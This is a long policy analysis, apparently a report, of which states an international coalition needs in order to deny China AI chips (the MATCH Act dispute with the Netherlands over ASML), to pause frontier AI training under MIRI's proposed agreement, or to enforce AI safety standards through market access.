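Controls on American firms alone couldn't cut off China's access to chipmaking equipment, because China could turn to Dutch and Japanese suppliers. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands also limited exports of some DUV machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year.

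The three countries still differ on servicing. American law forbids the toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials to maintain equipment at advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still do so, even for machines they could no longer sell there. ChinaTalk puts the income from such work at up to 25% of a company's total. American companies therefore lose income that their foreign competitors don't, while the Chinese factories keep running.

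The United States can also control foreign-made goods without the foreign government's consent. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over an item made abroad if American technology, software or equipment went into making it. When the Commerce Department used this rule against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, and Taiwan's government did not have to join the controls. The memory controls of December 2024 covered South Korean suppliers in a similar way.

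American policy on finished chips, by contrast, has loosened. The Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and in December 2025 it announced that it would also allow the more powerful H200. It licenses sales case by case. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200 but still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. After Congress released information about approved Nvidia and AMD sales, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that no further limits were necessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

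A government that wanted Chinese companies to depend on American suppliers could sensibly sell chips to China while withholding the tools to make them. The same policy makes little sense if the aim is to limit China's total compute, because each chip sold adds to that total. IO+ reports that European critics of American policy complain that Washington wants to restrict ASML's older chipmaking machines while Nvidia continues to sell AI chips to China. If the aim is to deny China compute, the United States is itself one of the suppliers that have not fully refused to sell.

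### The MATCH Act

The dispute over servicing and DUV machines led to a bill in Congress. In April, four senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, and the House of Representatives has a version that is identical in substance, according to ChinaTalk. The bill would write existing controls into law, so that a president alone could not remove them, and press allies to match them.

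The House version would ban sales of DUV lithography systems anywhere in China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted entities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Senate text mentions CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. It exempts existing factories in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, which protects allied chipmakers.

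The Senate text sets the following timetable, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments identify the equipment that forms chokepoints and the Chinese facilities that the controls should cover.
- Within 90 days, they brief Congress on their diplomacy, including positive incentives for allies.
- Within 150 days, they certify either that each allied supplier country has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security.
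- A single waiver can extend that deadline by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps to align.

If diplomacy fails, the bill requires the Commerce Department to extend American controls to the ally's equipment, either by controlling the machines directly or by restricting the use of essential components in them. It covers foreign products with any American content, as well as those containing chips that presumably depended on American technology at some stage. Few advanced machines would fall outside this definition.

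The sponsors present this as a matter of fairness as well as security. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* quotes Senator Ricketts, a Republican, as saying that the current imbalance "puts American companies last". Ricketts also argues that Beijing uses front companies to get around rules aimed at individual firms, which is the reason for countrywide controls.

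The technical case for restricting servicing is stronger than the case for banning new sales. Chinese factories have more than 300 ASML machines, and IO+ reports that the quality of their output would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year. Restricting servicing would affect the machines China has already stockpiled as well as any it buys later, so it would take effect much sooner than a sales ban.

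ChinaTalk doubts that the effect would be so complete. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and other employers could hire them if ASML left. Parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers in DUV machines, for which ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton are established suppliers. It is not entirely clear from the bill which parts they could still deliver, and a Chinese company might eventually supply lasers. A servicing ban would probably reduce output substantially, but an early and complete shutdown is unlikely.

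#### The Dutch refusal

The Dutch government began lobbying against the bill months before the public confrontation over it. By June 2026 cabinet members had gone to Washington for a second round of talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In July members of Congress moved to add the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. China objected to all three, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

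In November the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." According to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, his immediate aim was to get the bill out of the defence package. The next day ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to seek a public rejection from the European Commission.

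The government's objection is mainly about who decides what can be exported. It already restricts exports to China, but it prefers to judge licences case by case and to coordinate controls voluntarily, for example through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In that arrangement, 42 countries align their export rules for goods with military uses. The objection is also financial. China provided a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about a fifth in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimates that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%.

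Dassen also argues that restrictions would make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, but restrictions do give Chinese firms that incentive. ChinaTalk considers the argument a weak objection to the bill as a whole, but concedes that a ban could speed up the use of Chinese etching and deposition tools. The risk is smallest in lithography, where a domestic replacement would take longest and where ASML's refusal to sell would do the most to limit Chinese output.

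#### Where the bill stands

On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the export-control bills to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls this a significant endorsement. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the MATCH Act is much more likely to pass if it is attached to one.

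Negotiators also softened the servicing rule, so that ASML and other companies would need American permission to service restricted equipment in China instead of being banned from doing so. This reduces ASML's likely loss but does little to address the Dutch objection, since an American official would still decide what a Dutch company may do. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same package, would ban the sale to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, but would leave the older H200 under case-by-case licensing.

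The Dutch have kept up their campaign against the MATCH Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma planned an urgent trip to Washington, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. As of 8 December the act was not law. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called it too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for restricting exports to China, so the act could still pass after a delay.

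### Coercion and consent

The United States may seem not to need the Netherlands if it can control ASML's exports through American technology. The Huawei case supports this view. TSMC obeyed an American rule because it could not run its factories without American tools, and its compliance closed Huawei's most important foreign source of processors. The United States obtained the compliance a coalition needed directly from the company.

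ASML would face similar pressure. A company that broke the rule could be fined, have its assets seized or lose access to American technology. Complying would end ASML's Chinese servicing income, but without American components it might be unable to make machines for anyone. ASML would therefore have good reason to comply, even if the Dutch government disapproved.

Disabling ASML is the harshest penalty and also the least credible, because it would damage Washington's own effort to build up chip production. TSMC's new plants in Arizona need ASML's machines as much as its plants in Taiwan do. Barrett's trade-off between severity and credibility applies here, though smaller penalties such as fines would avoid much of the problem.

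Whether the company complies also depends on its government not interfering. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop American companies and their European subsidiaries from working on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments ordered companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. The Netherlands could similarly put ASML under conflicting legal duties, and so could China, whose blocking rules expose companies to legal risk when they comply with foreign restrictions.

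ChinaTalk gives three reasons to expect less resistance this time. Negotiations with the Netherlands and Japan go back at least to the Biden administration, so the demand would not surprise them. Both governments have also tacitly accepted American action against smuggling banned tools through other countries. And European leaders in 1982 saw the pipeline as important to their energy security, whereas the MATCH Act mainly threatens the income of particular companies. The third reason is the weakest, because the Dutch government now describes the matter as one of sovereignty and national security.

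Even an ally that stands aside can withhold help with enforcement. Dutch officials can inspect shipments, question companies and investigate suspicious resales on Dutch territory, but American officials need permission to do so. A government that regards the rule as illegitimate might do only the minimum. Over time, European suppliers could also try to replace the American parts in their machines. The bill's zero threshold makes that difficult, but each part they replaced would weaken Washington's leverage over them.

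The Senate text treats coercion as a stopgap. It calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and lets the Commerce Department lift the extended controls once an ally adopts equivalent ones. If the ally later weakens its rules, the American controls must return within 60 days. The ally can therefore run the restrictions itself or have Washington run them, but it can't choose a looser policy.

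Coercion can therefore substitute for a chokepoint holder's agreement for some time, perhaps years, as it did with TSMC. The United States is still not a sufficient coalition in the strict sense, because the arrangement fails if the other government actively resists. A denial meant to last a decade would eventually need Dutch consent, which may become harder to get, since a government that has fought the rule in public will find it more difficult to adopt as its own.

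### The effect on China

China has much less AI compute than the United States, in large part because it is short of chips. For example, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. China has abundant energy, so Epoch AI attributes the gap to Huawei's chips, which are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's and far fewer in number.

Supporters of denial can reasonably credit the lithography controls with keeping SMIC, which lacks EUV machines, at an older generation of fabrication. Huawei also lacks unrestricted access to TSMC. As the theory predicts, the shortage appears at the layers of the supply chain that foreign suppliers have closed and China can't yet replace.

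But the comparison doesn't measure how much of the gap the controls caused. American companies had a large lead in chip design before October 2022 and have since spent heavily on data centres, so they would probably be ahead even if China could buy chips freely. Horinger is also a single site built around Huawei's chips, while other Chinese data centres use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled. There is good evidence that denial has limited China's supply of compute, but it supports only a rough guess at how much.

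A gap in compute also doesn't necessarily produce an equal gap between models, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model can acquire some of the stronger one's abilities with much less compute than developing them independently would take. Closing every layer of the chip supply chain would not prevent this, because no chip has to cross a border.

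In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report from November. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

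An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip denial has limited what Chinese developers can do independently, and they have caught up partly by drawing on American training runs. If the other two are right, Chinese developers have found ways to do more with fewer chips, and denial restrains their abilities less than one would expect from the hardware figures.

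The public evidence does not settle this, since developers rarely disclose everything they train on, and both sides have reasons to favour their own account. Either way, a developer that relies on distillation still needs chips to train its model and many more to serve it to millions of users. Chip denial is therefore better at limiting how widely China can use advanced AI than at keeping it from gaining a particular ability. A coalition that wants to keep China from gaining such an ability would also have to control access to the strongest models. For that it would need the United States, where most frontier developers are based, far more than it would need the Netherlands or Taiwan.

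## Pausing frontier training worldwide

A coalition can deny chips to China with a handful of suppliers. A training pause has to bind developers that already have their chips. The usual argument about who must take part has four steps:

1. If one developer able to train frontier models carries on, the pause fails.
2. Only its home state can reliably make a developer stop, so every state with a frontier developer is indispensable.
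3. Developers behind the frontier keep improving, so the coalition also needs any state whose developers could catch up before the pause ends.
4. The coalition can do without those later entrants if it can keep advanced chips from them.

On this argument, the United States and China must join, and every other state must either join or lack enough chips for frontier training. Whether that is right depends on how long the pause should last and how capable a model must be for the pause to cover it.

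### How much time a partial pause buys

One continuing developer certainly defeats a pause whose aim is that nobody trains a certain kind of model. If the aim is to gain time, for safety research or for legislation, Cornes's weaker-link rule applies instead. Let *t*ᵢ be the time that developers in state *i* would need to reach the forbidden level after the members stop. Then:

- time bought = the smallest *t*ᵢ among the states outside the coalition

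A pause meant to last *T* years needs every state whose *t*ᵢ is below *T*, unless the coalition can lengthen that state's *t*ᵢ by other means.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives rough estimates of two of these times. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

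By this estimate, China's participation adds about a year and a half to a pause if the United States takes part, but a Chinese pause alone would add no time because American developers are already at the frontier. A five-month pause needs only the United States, a one-year pause also needs China, and a five-year pause needs other states as well. MIRI wants a pause that could last decades.

The estimate of a couple of years may be too long. Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An outsider with enough chips could start from the best of these instead of first building its own model of that quality.

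### How far the Chinese developers trail

The six-month figure dates from 2025, but newer measurements are close to it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every model to lead it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, from mathematics to software engineering, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the nine used problems that developers could not have seen, so training on the answers can't explain those results. In November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

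Other reports make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's finding that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in October. But a gap of a few percent can equal several months of progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A model 3% below that would be about five points behind. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points is four or five months of progress. Stanford and China Daily may use quite different scales, so this calculation only illustrates how the percentages and the estimates in months can agree.

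The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A pause aimed at models that can break into computer systems might therefore gain more time than the general index suggests.

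Six months is still a fair central guess for how far behind China is, with four to nine a reasonable range. That figure measures how long ago American developers had similar models. China would reach the current American level in the same time only if its developers moved as fast as the Americans had. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, but the average gap in scores was eight points. At the longer-run pace of 14 points a year, closing that gap would take about seven months.

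Chinese developers might well move more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek has admitted it lacks the chips to offer its V4 Pro model to most customers. Distillation could bring Chinese developers close to the last American model released before the pause, but not much beyond it, because there would be no newer American model to copy. Brookings considers distillation only a partial explanation of China's progress, so losing it would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

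Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, and MIRI warns that a country outside a pause would gain a great deal if even a few of them moved there.

### Could another state make them stop?

The argument's second step assumes that outsiders can't stop a developer whose government wants it to continue. The obvious way to try to stop Chinese developers is to deny them chips. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A developer using 100,000 of them at 40% of their rated speed could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's proposed limit, in about a month. China's own chip industry can also support some frontier training. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

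Chip denial can therefore slow China, but it can't impose a pause that starts soon. China is even less able to impose one on the United States, which has far more compute. Any pause longer than several months needs both countries.

The American and Chinese governments would face different tasks at home. Gul describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Washington could stop most American frontier training by binding those three companies. In China, dozens of companies train competitive models, including Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. The weakest-link rule applies again there, because Beijing would have to stop every company that could get near the frontier.

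Other governments have much weaker claims to a veto. The coalition could manage without Britain if it had the United States, because American law can bind Google DeepMind's parent company. France has a stronger claim if the pause's threshold is low enough to cover models somewhat below the frontier, like Mistral's.

### MIRI's agreement and its thresholds

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 limits training by the number of operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. For existing models, it would ban further training above 10²³ operations, because nobody can recall open-weight models but governments can stop developers from improving them substantially.

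An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could admit others later. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that manages the limits. In an emergency, that body's director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run in writing. Both governments would thus have a formal veto in addition to the practical one that comes from having the leading developers.

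The limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also expect algorithms to keep improving. On past trends, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

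Because of that trend, a ban with a lower threshold would stay effective for longer. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations to train today. After *n* years it would need 10²⁶ ÷ 3ⁿ, which falls to 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years. A ban on runs above 10²⁶ would let developers build that model as soon as their methods improved slightly, while a ban on runs above 10²⁴ would prevent them from building it for about four years.

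A lower threshold also means the coalition needs more states. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues use, those chips would cost about $31 million, which many companies and nearly any government could afford. Performing 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which would cost $3.1 billion. A short pause with a high threshold might need only the United States and China, but better algorithms would soon make it ineffective. Almost any country with a modern data centre could break a pause with a low threshold.

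Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence, as well as restricting chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and another such advance could arrive with little warning. Their proposal would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a facility open to inspection. At the rate they give for 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed elsewhere would take nearly two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations.

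### The states that stay out

Critics of the agreement often object that careful states would slow down while a reckless one raced ahead. MIRI accepts that a pause can't remove the danger entirely unless it covers the whole world. It replies that a coalition can still slow such a state and make its efforts easy to notice, and it recommends both inducements and penalties. Members would share supervised computing power for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs of taking part. States outside the coalition would lose access to new chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of those states' AI services.

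Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere. If a state moved towards superintelligence regardless, they could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling hardware. The same measures would apply to a member that left, which would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters. Each of these measures depends on different states:

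| Measure | States it depends on |
|---|---|
| Denying new chips and equipment | Chokepoint holders, including the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea |
| Preventing outsiders from renting compute | Host states |
| Banning outsiders' AI services | Large markets |
| Punishing people who help banned research | States where AI researchers live or hold citizenship |
| Sharing supervised compute | Host states, above all the United States |
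| Sanctions, cyber operations and seizure | Mainly the United States and China |

MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands alongside the United States and China as key participants because of their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan could accept limits on AI despite its disputed status, in the same way it already accepts nuclear limits. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party, and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

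Yet if the United States and China both take part, denying chips to outsiders doesn't strictly require any other chokepoint holder. China, the country best placed to replace foreign suppliers, would be in the coalition and refusing to sell. Most outsiders have almost no chip industry, so cutting off one layer of the supply chain would be enough to deny them chips. Washington could probably do that for a while even against Taiwan's wishes, as it did when it got TSMC to stop making Huawei's chips. A chokepoint holder that stayed out would also need foreign suppliers. South Korea, for example, has memory and advanced fabrication, but it can't make leading AI processors without Dutch machines and American design software.

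Several holdouts together would be a more serious problem than one. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea cover most of the chip supply chain, and could in time replace the American parts and software they use. Together they could block a long pause, although none of them now has a frontier developer.

Chip controls also don't affect the chips that outsiders already have. Countries other than the United States and China had around three million H100-equivalents in October 2025, if their 18% share of deliveries applies to Stanford HAI's world total. That is enough for thousands of 10²⁴-operation training runs every month. These chips will take years to wear out or become obsolete, and a developer could break the pause well before then. MIRI therefore calls it vital for countries with very large numbers of advanced chips to join. A coalition can rely on chip controls instead of membership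 for a country that has few chips today, but it would need a Gulf state with a finished multi-gigawatt campus to join.

Even when it works, denying a state chips only delays it. If the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling to a third each year, cutting an outside state's computing power to a tenth delays that state by about 2.1 years, and cutting it to a hundredth delays the state by about 4.2. The decline would probably slow if coalition members stopped their own research, since they employ most of the people responsible for it. MIRI expects that a state with little compute would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through better algorithms. A coalition that wants the pause to last decades would still have to bring in most of the states it had at first only denied chips.

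### Whether the two governments would rather stop

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. If the two governments became worried enough to consider one, they could still face either a coordination problem or a prisoners' dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the problem is one of trust. They start from two assumptions used to justify a race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first. If both are true, they argue, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, because a state about to fall behind for good has reason to attack. It also raises the risk that humans lose control of the systems and that liberal democracy in the United States doesn't survive. They conclude that the United States and its rival should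 both prefer a mutual halt to winning the race.

Suppose, for illustration, that two states each value both stopping at 10, both racing at 2, and stopping alone at 0. Each values racing alone at 6, because it might win but might also lose control of what it builds. If *p* is the chance that the other side stops, stopping has an expected value of 10*p* and racing has one of 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Stopping is better whenever *p* is above one third, so reassurance that the other side will stop can be enough to make a state stop too. But if racing alone is worth 12, the expected value of racing rises to 10*p* + 2, and racing is better whatever the other side does.

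The disagreement is therefore mainly about how risky a government thinks winning would be. A leader who thinks engineers will keep control of superintelligence may value racing alone at 12, and no amount of trust would change that leader's decision. Katzke and Futerman's argument is sound for governments that share their fears, but those governments need the least persuading.

MIRI compares a pause to a wartime alliance, citing Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist who backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who fought Japan together. It thinks one of the two governments could plausibly be fairly sure that superintelligence would be fatal while the other has serious doubts about continuing. MIRI admits that the threat from AI is less clear than an invading army. A pause would also have to begin before anyone has built superintelligence,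 so governments could not see that the threat was real as wartime allies could.

### Starting without either superpower

If neither superpower will begin a pause, other states could try to make them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer, which therefore can't regulate models when they are created but has some influence over how companies use them. Middle powers can't form a sufficient coalition for a pause, so they can only put pressure on the two superpowers, which can.

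One proposal would have them do this through a binding treaty, which would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and ban imports of their AI services. Each dangerous step outside an agreed verification system would trigger a penalty fixed in advance, ranging from stricter export controls to complete economic isolation. All members would impose the penalty together, so that no state faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, the treaty would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent attack that justified self-defence.

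The entry rule serves the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's. Governments can sign while the coalition is too weak to matter, without provoking a superpower. As the coalition grew, states would lose more by staying out, until one superpower joined to gain an advantage over the other.

The table tests some possible groups, using approximate 2026 shares with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Treaty takes effect? |
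|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Japan, UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| Those six with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Japan, UK, Canada and South Korea | 14% | 21% | No |

The EU has most of the first group's GDP and India has most of its people, so the treaty could start with 28 countries. Rich democracies alone would have far too few people. No state has a veto, because countries other than the United States and China have about 57% of the world's GDP and 79% of its people. But without India, the treaty would need several other populous countries, and without the EU, it would need most of the other large economies.

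#### What the threshold says about leverage

Meeting the 20% conditions doesn't by itself give a coalition much leverage over developers. The EU and India could close large markets to American AI services, which would cost OpenAI, Anthropic and Google revenue. They could also stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines, which would eventually limit the supply of new chips to both superpowers. The other successful group would add Japanese equipment and South Korean memory, giving it more leverage over chips, which neither percentage measures. A coalition without the EU could also reach 20% on both counts and have no control over lithography.

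The Netherlands shows the mismatch best. If it left the first group, the group's share of world GDP would fall by only about one percentage point, but the group would lose its strongest means of pressure. The drafters could require particular chokepoint holders to ratify before the treaty takes effect, as the nuclear test ban treaty does with 44 states. But a superpower could then block the treaty by winning over just one of them.

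Even if the coalition included the Netherlands, its pressure would take effect slowly. American developers could keep training on the chips already in American data centres. If TSMC's factories could run without ASML's maintenance for as long as IO+ expects Chinese factories to, a servicing ban would take more than a year to affect the supply of new chips, and longer to affect training.

Critics mainly argue that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at lasting dominance. Supporters answer that the treaty includes self-defence for this reason, and that economic measures could at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared military ones. This answer is weak for most possible members, because few could credibly threaten force against the United States or China, and those that could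 would risk a war.

The United States could also press members one at a time. It could offer one government a trade deal and threaten another's exports, and the first to leave would probably get the best terms. Its dispute with the Netherlands over the MATCH Act is a mild example involving a much smaller issue. Supporters suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. These would discourage members from leaving but also make governments more reluctant to sign, particularly those most exposed to American pressure.

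Supporters ultimately rely on conviction to prevent separate deals. They think a government would resist such a deal if it believed that superintelligence, even in the best case, would leave its country at the mercy of the United States. Governments that only wanted better terms of trade or a share of the AI industry could settle with Washington at any time.

Forethought, a research organisation, recommends nearly the opposite. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and advises middle powers to use the United States' need for their help in staying ahead of China. This would be much easier for middle powers, since they would be working with their main ally. But the Dutch machines and South Korean memory that could put pressure on American developers would then help those developers train faster.

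## Enforcing safety standards through market access

Middle powers have little hope of forcing American developers to stop training, but they could ask for much less. A standards club lets developers keep training and selling if they follow shared safety rules, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Developers would give up far less by following these rules than by halting training, so a weaker threat can be enough to make them comply.

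The coalition threatens developers with the loss of customers. A developer weighs the total profit it would lose, and it matters little which countries that profit comes from. The coalition's leverage therefore depends mostly on the combined value of its members' markets, so many different groups of states can work, as in the six-state example.

### What a developer would lose

A developer complies if the profit it would lose in the club exceeds the cost of compliance. If *P* is its yearly worldwide profit, *s* the share it earns in the club and *C* the yearly cost of compliance, the condition is:

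- *s* × *P* > *C*

Suppose a developer makes a profit of 40 worldwide and earns 15% of it in the club's market. Leaving that market would cost it 6, so it would comply with a standard that costs 2 to meet but leave if compliance cost 8. It would comply with the more expensive standard only if the club's share of its profit were above 20% (8 ÷ 40). A club that is too small to enforce a demanding standard can recruit more members or set a less demanding one.

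The table applies this example to real groups, using approximate shares of world GDP in 2026 as a stand-in for shares of the developer's profit.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Profit at stake | Complies at a cost of 2? | Complies at a cost of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Japan, UK, Canada and South Korea | 14% | 5.6 | Yes | No |
| EU | 18% | 7.2 | Yes | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 8.4 | Yes | Yes |
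| United States | 26% | 10.4 | Yes | Yes |
| EU, Japan, UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 12 | Yes | Yes |

No state belongs to all three of the groups that can enforce the costlier standard, so none is indispensable. GDP is only a rough guide to market share. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell in China, which produces about 17% of world GDP. Excluding China raises the EU's share to about 22%, which alone would change the result in the second case. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) estimates the EU's share of the AI market at about 20% based on AI spending, 22% based on the software market, and 15% based on world GDP adjusted for price levels. It settles on at least 15%.

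Coalition members can pool the leverage of their markets only if they share one set of rules. Suppose four countries each provide 4% of the developer's profit, or 1.6. If each had its own standard that cost 2 to meet, the developer would leave all four. With a common standard, it would comply, paying 2 once to keep 6.4.

Middle powers are some way from a common standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that almost all of them regulate the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else, including which models they cover. Only the EU and South Korea combine a definition based on the model itself with a numerical threshold. Most of the others use a written description or the kind of content a model produces.

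### One version or two

A developer that stays in the club's market must also decide what to sell elsewhere. It applies the club's standard worldwide if selling two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere. Two versions require duplicate engineering and maintenance, while a single compliant version adds the running costs of compliance in every market and may lose customers who would have preferred the other version. The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies extend European rules in this way.

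Suppose keeping two versions costs the developer 3 a year, and selling only the compliant version everywhere costs a tenth of the profit it earns outside the club. If the club's share is 15%, the developer earns 34 outside it, so switching would cost 3.4 and it keeps two versions. At a share of 25%, both options cost 3. Above 25%, the developer applies the standard worldwide because that costs less than keeping two versions.

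Siegmann and Anderljung point out that companies make both decisions at once, which changes the earlier result. The developer with a compliance cost of 2 pays 5 in total if it adds a second version, which is still less than the 6 it would lose by leaving. But for the developer with a compliance cost of 8, a 20% share is no longer enough. It breaks even at about 27%, where its profit of 10.9 in the club equals 8 for compliance plus 2.9 for extending the standard. At that share, extending the standard costs less than adding a second version, so as the club grew, this developer would go straight from leaving the club's market to following its rules everywhere.

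The cost of keeping two versions of a model, one for the club and one for other markets, depends on when in the model's development the rules take effect. A rule about training data might require a developer to train a separate model, which would be very expensive. A label on AI-generated images is easy to switch off outside the club. Tests for dangerous abilities are more likely to have worldwide effects, because a developer can test a model once and use the results everywhere. But the developer could still add a safeguard only inside the club.

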